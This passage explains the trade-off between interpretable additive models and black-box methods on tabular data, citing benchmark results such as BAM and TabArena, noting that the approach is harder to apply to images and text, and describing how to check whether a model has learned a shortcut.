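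The loss of accuracy can be much larger when features interact. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that on hourly bike rentals, an additive model with one curve per feature had a typical error of 100 rentals. Adding terms for pairs of features cut this to 49. But with 13 features, the software's default setting allows 65 pair terms, and Koike argues that the curves and surfaces in such models are often too irregular for an expert to check. BAM instead adds up 15 simple bumps, each depending on at most two features. Its error was 66, so making the model readable lost some of the accuracy gained from pair terms.

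The strongest black boxes have also improved. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 tabular datasets by Elo, a rating system from chess. In mid-2025, the leader was 80 points above tuned and combined models from CatBoost, a widely used kind of boosted tree, which means winning about 61% of comparisons. In an October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the lead was 415 points, or about 92% of comparisons. The new leader, TabFM, is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 16% lower error than a tuned CatBoost model. Koike compared additive models only with XGBoost and a small neural network, so the gap between additive models and the current leaders is probably wider than those results suggest.

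The argument is harder to apply to images and text. Age means the same thing in every row of a table, but a pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so a curve for each pixel would be useless to an expert. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive on tables, especially small ones, but not where complicated interactions dominate.

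A readable model can still learn the wrong pattern, as the pneumonia model did. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents another additive model and warns that its rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts. After experts edit the suspect terms, the team should therefore compare the edited model with the best black box on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome. If the black box is no longer more accurate there, its earlier advantage probably came from the shortcut.
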